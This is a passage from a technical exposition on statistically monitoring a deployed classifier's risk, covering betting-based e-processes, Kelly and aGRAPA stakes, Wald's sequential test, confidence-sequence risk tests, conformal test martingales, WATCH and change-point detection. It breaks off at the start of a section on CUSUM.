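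### A stake that is too large

If the gambler instead stakes 5, half the permitted maximum, against the same risk of 20%, an error multiplies the wealth by 5.5 and a correct answer halves it. The growth rate is 0.2 × ln 5.5 + 0.8 × ln 0.5, or about −0.21, so the wealth typically shrinks by about a fifth with each part. After 100 parts with 20 errors, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the classifier errs twice as often as the operator allows.

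The expected factor is 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.5, so expected wealth grows by half with each part. This average comes almost entirely from extremely rare runs with many more errors than usual. An operator has only one run, and its wealth follows the growth rate. A gambler who wants an alarm therefore maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, because maximising expected wealth would always lead to the largest possible stake.

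At a risk of 20%, the growth rate is positive for stakes below about 2.6 and negative above that. Overbetting reduces growth more than underbetting does. Half the Kelly stake gives 80% of the best growth rate, while twice the Kelly stake gives only 42%.

### Estimating the stake from past losses

The Kelly stake depends on the true risk, which the operator does not know. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace it with an estimate. They look for the constant stake that would have made the gambler richest on the losses so far, which solves

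sum of (*z*_*i* − *ε*) / (1 + *λ*(*z*_*i* − *ε*)) = 0,

and they use that stake for the next loss. They call the rule GRAPA, for "growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative". Solving the equation numerically at every step is slow, so they also give an approximate version, aGRAPA. It replaces 1/(1 + *y*) by 1 − *y*, which is accurate when *y* is small, and yields

*λ*_*t* = (*m* − *ε*) / (*s*² + (*m* − *ε*)²),

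where *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance of the losses before step *t*. The stake rises when the average loss is far above the target and when the losses vary little.

Timans and colleagues use this rule, but they set negative values to zero, since they bet only that the risk is too high, and cap values at 1/(2*ε*). For the parts classifier this cap is 5, which ensures that no single loss takes more than half the capital. Dubey and Huo also use aGRAPA in their simulations.

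If the classifier's risk is 20%, the mean of the losses settles at 0.2 and their variance at 0.16, so the stake settles at 0.1/0.17, or about 0.59. The growth rate is then 0.036, and the wealth takes about 82 parts to reach 20, compared with 67 for the Kelly stake. The estimate of 82 again leaves out the overshoot, and also the time the gambler needs to learn the risk. Timans and colleagues collect 100 labels before testing begins so that the running averages can settle.

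When losses are either 0 or 1, GRAPA has an exact solution, the Kelly formula with the observed error rate in place of *p*, so aGRAPA's approximation isn't needed. But early error rates are unreliable. After one error in the first two parts, the exact stake is 4.4, far too large if the true risk is 20%, while aGRAPA's is 0.98. With a 10% target, aGRAPA never stakes more than 1.11, so the cap of 5 has no effect. These smaller stakes make wealth grow more slowly when the classifier fails badly. At a true risk of 50%, wealth takes about 11 parts to reach 20 with aGRAPA's long-run stake and about 6 with the Kelly stake.

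The cap matters for losses that take values between 0 and 1. If every loss were 0.15, the variance would be zero and the formula would give a stake of 20, twice the permitted maximum.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compared several adaptive rules over 1,000 simulated observations, with 100 repetitions, and found that the rules accumulated wealth at similar rates. But testing 1,000 candidate means on 1,000 observations took 197 seconds on a laptop with Kelly's rule and 0.35 seconds with aGRAPA, so an operator who runs a separate wealth process for each of many cutoffs has a practical reason to prefer aGRAPA.

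### Spreading the capital over several stakes

The gambler can divide the starting capital among several accounts and keep a different constant stake in each, instead of estimating the best stake. The average of several valid wealth processes is also valid, because an average of quantities with expected values of at most 1 has an expected value of at most 1. Statisticians call this strategy the method of mixtures. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas trace it to Ville's 1939 thesis and to Wald, and credit Herbert Robbins and his collaborators with applying it to confidence sequences, which are confidence bounds that hold at all times at once.

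The gambler can split the capital equally among the three Kelly stakes in the table. The total then reaches 20 no later than when one account has grown to 60 times its initial share. By the same first-order arithmetic, that takes at most about 335, 92 and 27 parts at risks of 15%, 20% and 30%. The best single stake for each risk takes 245, 67 and 20 parts, but the gambler would have to know the risk to choose it. A gambler who guessed a risk of 20% and kept to a stake of 10/9 would need about 780 parts if the risk were really 15%.

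The three accounts are equivalent to one account whose stake is the average of the three stakes, weighted by the money in each account. This stake starts at 1.30. It rises to 1.50 if the first answer is an error, because the account with the largest stake gains the most, and falls to 1.24 if the first answer is correct. A mixture thus adapts to the losses without requiring any estimates. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report excellent results with an evenly spaced grid of stakes. They recommend adding stakes slowly as data arrive, so that the grid eventually comes close to the unknown best stake.

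### What "growth-rate optimal" means

Timans and colleagues call a stake growth-rate optimal if it maximises the expected logarithm of the wealth when the claim is false. The claim can be false in countless ways, and each has its own best stake. At a constant risk of 15% the best stake is 0.56, and at 30% it is 2.22. They therefore go too far when they say that following this principle gives their monitor the greatest possible efficiency among all wealth processes. The betting rule they use, aGRAPA, also reaches only 82% of the best growth rate at a risk of 20%. Elsewhere they describe aGRAPA as approximately optimal, citing *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), which treats the choice of stakes as the key influence on how well a betting method performs.

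*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) defines optimality more carefully. An e-process is a non-negative process whose expected value, if the tested claim is true, is at most 1 at any stopping time. Every valid wealth process is an e-process. An e-process is universally log-optimal within a stated class if, with probability one, no other member of that class grows faster in the long run, whichever of the alternative distributions produced the data. The gambler must therefore adapt to an alternative that nobody has specified. However, the definition covers only long-run growth and one class of competitors, so it does not guarantee an alarm within the first hundred parts.

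### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's test compares two fully specified distributions. In the factory, the first might give each part an error probability of 10% and the second 20%. After each part, the inspector computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed losses under the second distribution divided by their probability under the first.

The inspector stops and decides for 20% at an upper threshold, or for 10% at a lower one. If *δ* is the permitted probability of wrongly deciding for 20%, and *β* that of wrongly deciding for 10%, Wald's approximations place the thresholds at (1 − *β*)/*δ* and *β*/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.1, the thresholds are 18 and 0.105, and the test needs about 54 parts on average, whichever distribution is true. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 100 parts for the same error probabilities.

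Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller expected sample size than Wald's sequential test (summarised in Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025, *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*).

### The wealth is a likelihood ratio

An error is twice as probable at a risk of 20% as at 10%, and a correct answer is 8/9 as probable. The Kelly stake multiplies the wealth by these same factors. In general, the Kelly stake for a risk *p* multiplies the wealth by *p*/*ε* after an error and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*) after a correct answer, so the wealth equals Wald's likelihood ratio for *p* against *ε* at every step.

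The correspondence also works in reverse. A stake *λ* is equivalent to the guess that the risk is

*ε* + *λε*(1 − *ε*).

A stake of 2 amounts to guessing that the risk is 28%, and a stake of 5 amounts to guessing that it is 55%. The larger stake fails because, when 20% of parts are errors, a risk of 10% fits the data better than a risk of 55%. The likelihood ratio therefore moves towards the 10% target, although both values are wrong. Adapting the stake amounts to revising the guess before each part. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas find this idea in a passing remark in Wald's textbook.

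For losses between 0 and 1, the operator may have no formula for the likelihood, but the wealth is still formally a likelihood ratio. If we take any distribution of losses with mean *ε* and multiply the probability of each value *z* by 1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*), the new probabilities add up to 1, and the gambler's factor is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The same bet works for every distribution with that mean, each paired with its own alternative, so the gambler doesn't need to write any of them down.

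### From two thresholds to a test of power one

Wald's test requires two known distributions, while the monitor requires only a ceiling on the loss and a target for the risk. Wald's test also has a lower threshold, which the monitor lacks. A classifier with a risk of 10% would usually reach that threshold after about 50 parts and pass, and testing would end. The monitor stops only at the upper threshold because a deployed classifier may deteriorate the following week. A wealth that has fallen to 0.1 can therefore still recover and cause a false alarm, so the monitor needs a threshold of 20 at *δ* = 0.05, where Wald's test could use 18.

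Without a lower threshold, the test can have power one, meaning that it is certain to stop if the claim is false but has probability at most *δ* of ever stopping if the claim is true. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed such tests in the late 1960s. Wald's test cannot have power one, because it accepts a false claim with probability *β*. A power-one test may run forever when the claim is true. This suits a monitor, which should keep running while the model is healthy, but it would be a serious drawback in an experiment that has to end with an answer.

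The optimality theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz does not apply to a test that may never stop. Agrawal and colleagues provide a lower bound that does. For independent data from a fixed distribution, every power-one test needs on average at least

ln(1/*δ*) / KL_inf

observations when the claim is false. KL_inf measures how far the true distribution is from the claim. For each distribution that the claim allows, one takes the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation, and KL_inf is the lowest of these values. If the classifier errs on 20% of parts, the nearest permitted distribution has a risk of 10%, and KL_inf is 0.044, the growth rate of the Kelly stake. Any test with a false-alarm level of 5% therefore needs at least 67 parts on average. Betting at the Kelly stake needs at most 83, so a gambler who knew the risk would have little left to gain from another method.

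A test that must detect every possible violation, however small, pays an additional price. Agrawal and colleagues show that, as the distance from the claim shrinks, the expected sample size for some sequences of alternatives is of order at least

(1/KL_inf) × ln ln(1/KL_inf).

The double logarithm grows slowly, from about 2.0 for a risk one percentage point above the target to about 2.5 for a risk a tenth of a point above it. Most of the long wait to detect a small violation therefore comes from 1/KL_inf, which even a gambler who knew the risk could not avoid.

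### When an alarm is certain

A constant stake does not give power one. With a stake of 10/9, the wealth tends to fall at any constant risk below about 14.5%, so a classifier with a risk of 13% may never trigger an alarm. The three-account mixture has the same weakness below about 12.4%. To detect every constant violation, a mixture must include stakes arbitrarily close to zero.

Timans and colleagues nevertheless claim, without further limiting the stakes, that an alarm is certain if the risk exceeds the target at all but finitely many steps. In their proof, they first show that the average change in the logarithm of the wealth stays close to its expected value. They then apply the small-stake approximation to that expected value and treat both the stake and the smallest excess of the risk over the target as positive constants. The logarithm would then rise without limit, so an alarm would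 be certain.

The approximation fails for large stakes because it leaves out the penalty for variability. With a stake of 5 and a risk of 20%, it predicts growth of 0.5 per part, but the true rate is −0.21. The wealth raised to the power 0.39 is then a supermartingale, because its expected factor per part is just below 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 and raises the alarm is at most 20 to the power −0.39, or 31%.

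Violations that fade away cause a different problem. Suppose the risk exceeds the 10% target by 0.1/*t*² at part *t*, so that it is 20% at the first part, 12.5% at the second, and approaches 10% after that. The claim is false at every part, but the excess has no positive lower bound. No permitted stake exceeds 10, so the expected wealth never exceeds the product of the terms 1 + 1/*t*², which is about 3.68. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 3.68/20, or 18%, whatever stakes the gambler chooses, although the lemma as stated guarantees an alarm. The operator loses little in this case, since the excess adds up to fewer than 0.2 errors over all time.

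The stake can also be too small. A gambler who always stakes zero follows the rules but never raises an alarm. The aGRAPA stake is zero whenever the average loss so far is at or below the target, which can delay detection after a long healthy period. Stakes may still approach zero if they do so slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas propose one rule in which the stake shrinks roughly like 1/√(*t* ln *t*). Under a constant violation, the expected gains then grow without limit, while the penalty for variability grows only like ln ln *t*, so an alarm is still certain. The proof by Timans and colleagues does not cover this case.

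For losses of 0 or 1, the lemma holds under two added conditions. From some step on, the risk must exceed the target by at least a fixed amount Δ, and the stakes must stay between some positive minimum and Δ/(*ε*(1 − *ε*)), the Kelly stake for that excess. The expected change in the logarithm is then at least some fixed positive amount at every later step, even if the losses depend on one another, and the rest of the proof still holds. An operator who cares about risks of 15% or more can meet the second condition with a constant stake of 0.56.

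The aGRAPA rule also meets this condition if the errors are independent and the risk is constant. With a 10% target, its long-run stake is positive and below the Kelly stake for every risk above the target, so an alarm is certain. If the risk keeps changing, the running average may lag behind it and leave the stake too large for the current violation.

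## Testing the average risk with confidence bounds

An operator who sets the 10% target as "five points worse than in validation" does not know the limit exactly, because the 5% validation risk was estimated from a sample. If the classifier's true risk on validation photographs is 4%, the limit should be 9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test for this situation. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the deployed risk exceeds an upper confidence bound on the validation risk by more than a tolerance.

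### Two bounds and a tolerance

Before deployment, the operator computes the upper bound *U* on the validation risk, with a probability of at most *δ*_S that it is too low. After each new label, or each batch of labels, the operator computes a lower bound *L*_*t* on the deployed risk. These lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so the probability that any of them is ever too high is at most *δ*_T. The alarm comes at the first step where

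*L*_*t* > *U* + tolerance.

Suppose the deployed risk exceeds the validation risk by no more than the tolerance. If both bounds are correct, *L*_*t* is at most the deployed risk and *U* is at least the validation risk, so *L*_*t* cannot exceed *U* plus the tolerance. A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound, which has probability at most *δ*_S + *δ*_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually set both *δ*_S and *δ*_T to half of the false-alarm level *δ*.

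For the parts classifier, with 50 errors in 1,000 validation parts and *δ* = 0.01, each bound gets 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality gives *U* = 10.1% and an alarm line, *U* plus the tolerance, of 15.1%. It allows for the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have, but errors with a probability of 5% vary much less. A Chernoff bound, which uses this fact, gives *U* = 7.6% and an alarm line of 12.6%. Splitting *δ* unevenly would help little. With 0.009 for validation and 0.001 for deployment, *U* falls only to 7.4%, while the wealth needed to raise an alarm rises from 200 to 1,000.

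The validation sample never grows, so its margin of error never shrinks. If the deployed risk is 12%, two points over the intended limit, *L*_*t* approaches 12% as labels arrive but has at most a 0.5% chance of ever passing the alarm line of 12.6%. To detect this excess risk reliably, the operator needs a larger validation set or a limit that does not depend on validation, not more deployment data. A monitor with a fixed target of 10% can eventually detect a risk of 12%, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test also accepts a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%. A fixed limit suits an operator with a contract or a safety rule to meet. Comparison with validation is for checking whether the model has become worse than the one the developers tested.

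The tolerance can also be relative. The alarm condition then becomes

*L*_*t* > (1 + tolerance) × *U*.

This form suits losses whose units have no obvious meaning, such as the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas test for a 10% relative increase in that score. The relative form also magnifies the validation error. If the operator of the parts classifier allowed the risk to double, the intended limit would still be 10%, but the alarm line would be twice 7.6%, or about 15%.

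### How a lower bound follows from bets

A gambler can bet against any candidate value *m* for the risk, not only the target. If the risk is constant, the lower confidence bound is the smallest candidate against which the gambler's wealth has not reached 1/*δ*. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth against the true risk ever reaches 1/*δ* is at most *δ*, so the probability that the bound ever exceeds the true risk is also at most *δ*.

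The ten parts from the earlier example show the correspondence. With a constant stake of 2, the three errors and three correct answers in the first six parts give a wealth of

(3 − 2*m*)³ × (1 − 2*m*)³

against the candidate *m*. This equals 10, the alarm threshold for *δ* = 0.1, at *m* = 0.112. The lower bound after six parts is therefore 11.2%, just above the target, and the wealth against the 10% target is 11.24, just above its threshold. One part earlier, the wealth was below 10 against every candidate, so the lower bound was zero.

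For a constant risk and a fixed target, checking whether the lower bound exceeds the target is the same test as checking whether the wealth has reached 1/*δ*. The bound also gives the operator an estimate of how high the risk is. Podkopaev and Ramdas rule out Wald's test because it requires knowing the loss distributions.

### A risk that alternates

The correspondence no longer holds when the risk changes over time. Suppose the factory has two machines that take turns supplying parts. The classifier misclassifies 2% of the parts from machine A and 16% of those from machine B. The average risk is 9%, within the 10% target, but the current risk exceeds the target every time a part comes from machine B.

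A gambler who knows the pattern can stake nothing on parts from A and 0.67 on parts from B, which is the Kelly stake for a risk of 16%. An error on a part from B multiplies the wealth by 1.6, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.93. The logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.017 on average per part from B, so the wealth reaches 100 after roughly 270 of them, or 540 parts in all. The resulting alarm is correct because the claim about the current risk is false.

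However, the operator could not use these bets to compute a valid lower bound on the running risk. The bound would rise above 10% while the running risk was 9%, because the gambler, by choosing when to bet, has given all the weight to B's parts. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore restrict the betting-based bound to deployed data with a common mean. For drifting data they use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which Steven Howard, Ramdas and colleagues published in 2021.

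This bound gives every step the same weight. Let *r*_*i* be the current risk at step *i* and *a*_*i* the average of the losses before it. For a fixed *λ* between 0 and 1, the bound uses the process

exp( *λ* × sum of (*z*_*i* − *r*_*i*) − *c*(*λ*) × sum of (*z*_*i* − *a*_*i*)² ), where *c*(*λ*) = −ln(1 − *λ*) − *λ*.

The first sum is the number of steps times the difference between the average loss and the running risk. The second measures how much the losses have varied. The method is called "empirical Bernstein" because it uses this measured variation where the older Bernstein inequality uses the true variance.

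The process is a supermartingale because of the inequality

exp( *λy* − *c*(*λ*)*y*² ) ≤ 1 + *λy* for *y* ≥ −1.

With *y* = *z*_*i* − *a*_*i*, the right-hand side has expected value 1 + *λ*(*r*_*i* − *a*_*i*) given the past. This is at most exp(*λ*(*r*_*i* − *a*_*i*)), so multiplying by exp(*λ*(*a*_*i* − *r*_*i*)) shows that the factor for step *i* has expected value at most 1. Ville's inequality then limits how far the average loss can ever rise above the running risk. The best *λ* depends on the unknown risk, so the bound uses a conjugate mixture, which averages the process over many values of *λ* weighted by a gamma distribution. The resulting bound has no simple formula and must be computed numerically.

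Equal weighting is somewhat slower to detect a large violation. By the first-order arithmetic used for the Kelly stake, a constant risk of 20% against a target of 10% takes at least 134 parts to reach a wealth of 20 with equal weighting, compared with 67 with the Kelly stake. At a risk of 12%, equal weighting takes only about a quarter longer than the Kelly stake. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar pattern in simulated data with a constant risk, where the betting-based bound was generally tighter only for small samples.

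They describe the drift setting as one with independent data, but the bound covers the average of the expected losses given the past, so it also holds when losses depend on one another. This version of the test can therefore handle dependence too, which Timans and colleagues present as an advantage of their method.

### Experiments with label shift and corrupted images

Podkopaev and Ramdas first simulated a label shift, which is a change in how common each class is. They used two overlapping classes, with 25% of the validation points in class 1. The best possible classifier for that mixture misclassifies about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0, which gives a validation risk of 12.7%. The risk falls as class 1 becomes rarer, reaching 8.7% when its share is 10%. With the tolerance of 0.05, the shift becomes harmful once the share of class 1 passes about 44%.

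The experiment covered 20 shares of class 1 between 10% and 90%, with 250 runs per share. Each run drew 40 batches of 50 deployed points and applied the test. The tests needed fewer points to raise an alarm when the shift was more harmful, and those based on betting bounds had the most power. The upper bound from 1,000 validation points was about 2.5 percentage points above the validation risk, which puts the alarm line near 20%. Shares of class 1 between roughly 44% and 53% are therefore harmful by the chosen definition, but their risk typically stays below the alarm line.

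The drift simulation began with the validation share of 25% and raised it by 10 points after every 200 observations until it reached 85%. Only the empirical-Bernstein bound was valid here, and the test based on it consistently detected the harmful increase. The current risk passed the limit at the 401st observation, but the running risk passed it only at about the 945th, because the earlier good results kept the average down.

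The next experiment used a small neural network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave it corrupted digits from the MNIST-C dataset in batches of 50 and tested for a 10-point increase in the error rate, with 50 runs per setting. The three corruptions were motion blur, a zigzag drawn over the digit, and translation, which shifts the digit's position. Only translation was consistently harmful, though people would probably consider it the mildest of the three. To check that this was not an accident of training, they trained five networks and got the same result with all of them.

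On CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs, they monitored a model that outputs sets of candidate labels. They had tuned the sets to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, with 95% confidence. They tuned on 1,000 images, used another 1,000 to compute the upper bound on the validation risk, and allowed a tolerance of five percentage points. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm. Tuning for a 5% miss rate made the sets larger and the fog less damaging, but the heaviest fog still triggered the alarm.

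These image experiments support the claim that the test separates harmful from benign shifts, but they do not help an operator choose between current and running risk. Each corrupted stream was corrupted from the first image, so the two risks were equal throughout. They differ only during part of the drift simulation.

The method is available in MAPIE, a Python library for measuring the uncertainty of predictions. In MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the upper bound on a classifier's validation risk is 0.080, and adding a tolerance of 0.05 puts the alarm threshold at 0.130. The monitor receives three streams of 800 labelled points in batches of 25. It raises no alarm on the stable stream, and it detects an abrupt change halfway through the second stream soon after it happens. It takes longer to detect a slow drift in the third. The example demonstrates the software on only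 one simulated stream of each kind, so it does not measure a false-alarm rate.

### Current risk or running risk

If the current risk never exceeds the target, neither does the running risk. Evidence that the running risk has exceeded the target is therefore also evidence that the current risk has exceeded it at some step. The reverse does not hold, as the two machines show.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, face the same choice when they test whether one forecaster is better than another. They distinguish a strong claim, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step, from a weak claim about the average, and they prefer to test the weak one. Few people would believe the strong claim about two unrelated forecasters, so they learn little from refuting it, only that the other forecaster was better at some step. In their main example, covering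 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, Choe and Ramdas conclude with 95% confidence that Las Vegas betting odds beat FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on average over most of the period.

This objection is weaker for a deployed model. Validation gave the operator of the parts classifier good reason to expect the current risk to stay within the target at every step, so refuting that expectation is informative. Choe and Ramdas themselves accept the strong claim for some comparisons, such as between two sets of forecasts by one data scientist, one of which uses more information.

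The right choice depends on whether good results at some times can offset bad results at others. If the factory pays the same amount for each misclassified part and has budgeted for a 10% error rate, the alternating stream costs less than planned and the operator has no reason to stop it, so the running risk is the relevant quantity. If all of machine B's parts go to one customer, that customer receives parts with a 16% error rate, and the good results on machine A's parts don't make up for that. Similarly, a medical model's good results by day don't make up for bad results at night. In these last two cases, the operator should test the current risk.

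Choosing the stricter claim does not guarantee that a monitor will find the violation. The average loss in the alternating stream is 9%, so every constant positive stake loses money in the long run, and the aGRAPA rule would usually stake zero and raise no alarm. Timans and colleagues' lemma on certain detection does not cover a risk that keeps returning below the target. To find the violation, the gambler has to bet according to which machine made each part. For an operator who already suspects B, the simplest solution is a separate monitor for B's parts, where the risk is a constant 16% and both tests check for the same violation.

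The running-risk claim has its own technical weakness because Podkopaev and Ramdas require it to hold at every step from the first. If the alternating stream starts with A, the running risk never exceeds 9%. If it starts with B, the running risk is 16% after one part, 11.3% after three and 10.4% after five, so the claim is false even though the long-run average is the same. The lower bound is too loose after five parts for this to matter in practice, but a brief burst of errors at the start of deployment could trigger an alarm that is correct by definition but of little use to the operator.

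*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* also tests the running risk. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead assumes that the risk jumps at an unknown time and stays at its new level. Under that assumption, the expected detection delay is shorter for larger jumps.

### Tests for any change in the data

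Other monitors test whether the data have changed at all. Many organisations track the inputs because true labels are absent or late, but Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. Conformal test martingales are wealth processes for this broader purpose, built from bets against the claim that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy this condition.

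Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, build the process in three steps. First, they give each observation a score, such as the true value minus the model's prediction. They then rank the new score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random, and divide the rank by the number of scores to get a p-value. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Finally, a gambler bets on whether the next p-value *p* will be high or low, multiplying the wealth by

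1 + *k*(*p* − 0.5),

where *k* is −1, 0 or 1. An evenly spread p-value averages 0.5, so the expected factor is 1 and the bet is fair. The gambler starts with a third of the capital on each *k* and redistributes 1% of the money equally at every step, so that no option runs out of funds. By Ville's inequality, an alarm threshold of 100 again limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. A false alarm now means an alarm on data that have not changed.

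Vovk and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of wines with quality ratings. They trained models on 1,000 white wines, ran the wealth process on another 1,000 white wines, and then switched to red. Over 1,000 simulations with a threshold of 100, the median delay after the switch was 55 wines when the score was a neural network's signed prediction error and 88 when it was the absolute error. With a support vector model in place of the neural network, the delays were 156 and 720. The score with the shortest median delay, 29 wines, ignored the quality ratings and measured the distance from a wine's chemical measurements to the nearest training example.

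This supports early warning, but the ranking of the scores also shows its limits. The size of the error is the score closest to a risk, and for every model tested it took longer to raise an alarm than the signed error did. The distance score was fastest because red and white wines differ chemically, and they would differ even if the model rated both equally well. In this dataset the switch did harm accuracy, so the early alarms were useful.

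Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such tests do not separate harmful shifts from benign ones. They ran conformal test martingales on their label-shift simulation, using a score designed to reflect the classifier's performance. In one experiment the share of class 1 drifted from 10% to 45%, which they consider benign, and in another it drifted from 50% to 85%, which is harmful. The wealth behaved similarly in both. The only drift the method detected consistently was a sharp one from 10% to 90%.

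They also started the process on data that had already shifted, with 75% of points in class 1 instead of 25%. The wealth did not grow, because data that have shifted before the first observation are exchangeable among themselves. Adding 100 unshifted points at the start helped, but many runs still missed the change. This comparison is harder on the method than its intended use, since Vovk and colleagues always run the process on held-out calibration data first, and they used at least 1,000 such points for the wines. Even then, each new score is ranked among all earlier ones, so as shifted data accumulate, new scores no longer look unusual and the wealth stops growing. Vovk and colleagues observed this decay in some of their runs. A monitor with a fixed target, such as a 10% error rate, avoids this problem because a 20% error rate remains above the target however long it lasts.

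Vovk and colleagues partially answer the objection about benign shifts. If the score depends only on predictions and true labels, and the model still performs well on the new inputs, the scores keep their old distribution and the test does not detect the shift, which is the desired result because the model needs no retraining. But a shift that changes the scores without raising the risk above the target can still cause an alarm. If the parts classifier's risk fell from 5% to 2%, the errors would no longer be exchangeable, so it would be correct to reject exchangeability even though the model had improved.

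### WATCH and the diagnosis of a shift

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to keep the speed of conformal tests while avoiding alarms for mild shifts. They distinguish a covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, from a concept shift, where that relation changes. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. An increase in young adult patients would be a mild covariate shift, because the training data contain many of them and their risk is easy to predict. A much older population would be an extreme covariate shift. A new microbe that affects children especially severely would be a concept shift.

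WATCH runs two wealth processes. One uses only the inputs and bets that they have changed. The other uses prediction errors and begins as an ordinary conformal test martingale. When the input process reaches a set level, WATCH starts to reweight the calibration data so that they resemble the new inputs. If patients under 30 have become twice as common, a calibration patient under 30 counts twice as much relative to the others as before. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones estimates these weights as data arrive. The main process then tests whether the new errors are normal for the new mix of inputs. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

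| Process on inputs | Process on reweighted errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| detects a change | no alarm | mild covariate shift |
| detects a change | alarm | extreme covariate shift |
| detects no change | alarm | concept shift |

A risk monitor does not identify what kind of change has occurred. A hospital whose patients are now older can collect training data from older patients, whereas a new microbe makes some of the existing labels misleading.

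In a test on medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a mild shift after 500 of 3,000 observations. The model's prediction intervals continued to contain the true value 90% of the time, as intended. The standard conformal test still raised alarms, whereas WATCH adapted, narrowed the intervals and raised none. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised an alarm only for the most severe of three mixtures of clean and corrupted images, while the standard test raised one even for the mildest.

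They also compared delays after concept shifts on three datasets, with a false-alarm level of 0.01 and 200 repetitions. WATCH took on average 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise an alarm. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied to how often the intervals missed the true value, took 537, 603 and 803. Standard conformal tests were about as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting does not explain the gap. One likely reason is that a conformal test uses the size and sign of each error, while the risk test uses only whether the interval missed. The risk test must also allow for uncertainty in the validation risk. Every shift in this comparison was harmful, so a test that responds to any change was not at a disadvantage. The results favour WATCH when a concept shift is the main worry, but they do not show that it is the better test of whether a risk exceeds a chosen target.

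WATCH's false-alarm bound also covers fewer cases than the method is meant to handle. It holds only when the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the estimated weights are exactly right. If the weights are imperfect, an alarm under a benign shift may reflect poor estimation rather than a failing model, and only the experiments support the expectation that WATCH will raise no alarm. Earlier versions of the paper also omitted from the main theorem a condition on how new observations may depend on the order of past ones. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and state that the claim WATCH tests satisfies it automatically.

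The diagnosis can be wrong when several things change together. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of an epidemic in which a disease becomes more common while mutations alter its symptoms. Both of WATCH's processes might then raise alarms, and someone using the table would attribute the failure to an extreme covariate shift, although the relation between symptoms and disease had also changed. The input process may also lack the power to detect a small shift, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the inputs are unchanged.

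*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measures how often benign shifts trigger a label-free detector for models pretrained to make predictions from tables. The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the data moves into the region where the model makes mistakes, and the detector cannot locate that region without labels. On average, it raised no alarm for only half of the benign shifts, and its false alarms included shifts in data on bank marketing, hospital readmissions and credit defaults. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence increased the share of benign shifts with no alarm to 83%, while the detection rate for harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. This requirement did not help on the bank marketing data, because the model's confidence collapsed there even though the shift was benign.

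## Treating the problem as detection of a change

Change-point detection assumes that the classifier is healthy at first and will fail at some unknown time. The operator wants to detect the failure as quickly as possible and accepts false alarms if they are rare enough. Walter Shewhart studied this problem in the 1920s for quality control in manufacturing. A single wealth process is poorly suited to this problem because the gambler keeps losing capital while the classifier is healthy and has to win it back after the failure.

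### Run length and worst-case delay

Let *ν* be the last part before the failure and *N* the part at which the monitor raises its alarm. If the classifier never fails, every alarm is false, and the expected value of *N* is the average run length. The operator requires this length to be at least 1/*δ*, so *δ* now limits the frequency of false alarms. With *δ* = 0.001, an operator who restarts the monitor after each false alarm will see an average of at least 1,000 healthy parts between false alarms.

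A monitor can meet a requirement on average run length and still be useless. Suppose a monitor draws a random number at the start. With probability 99% it raises an alarm at the first part, and otherwise it uses a threshold so high that its average run length is 100,000. Its overall average is still above 1,000. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs a rule of this kind and therefore uses a stricter condition, that the probability of a false alarm within the first *n* parts is at most *n* × *δ*.

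The delay depends on when the failure comes and on what the monitor recorded before it. Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a monitor by the worst case,

worst-case delay = largest value of E[ max(*N* − *ν*, 0) | data up to *ν* ],

where the maximum covers every failure time *ν* and every possible history before it. Moshe Pollak and David Siegmund used a milder criterion. It averages over the histories without a false alarm and takes only the worst failure time, so it never exceeds Lorden's. By Lorden's standard a single wealth process has no finite delay, since a long enough healthy period can shrink the wealth to any level.

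### CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

Suppose the operator knows that the classifier's risk will jump from exactly 10% to exactly 20%, but not when. For part *t*, the likelihood ratio *L*_*t* used in Wald's test is then 2 after an error and 8/9 after a correct answer. If the new risk applied from part *j* onwards, the evidence for the change by part *t* would be the product *L*_*j* × … × *L*_*t*.

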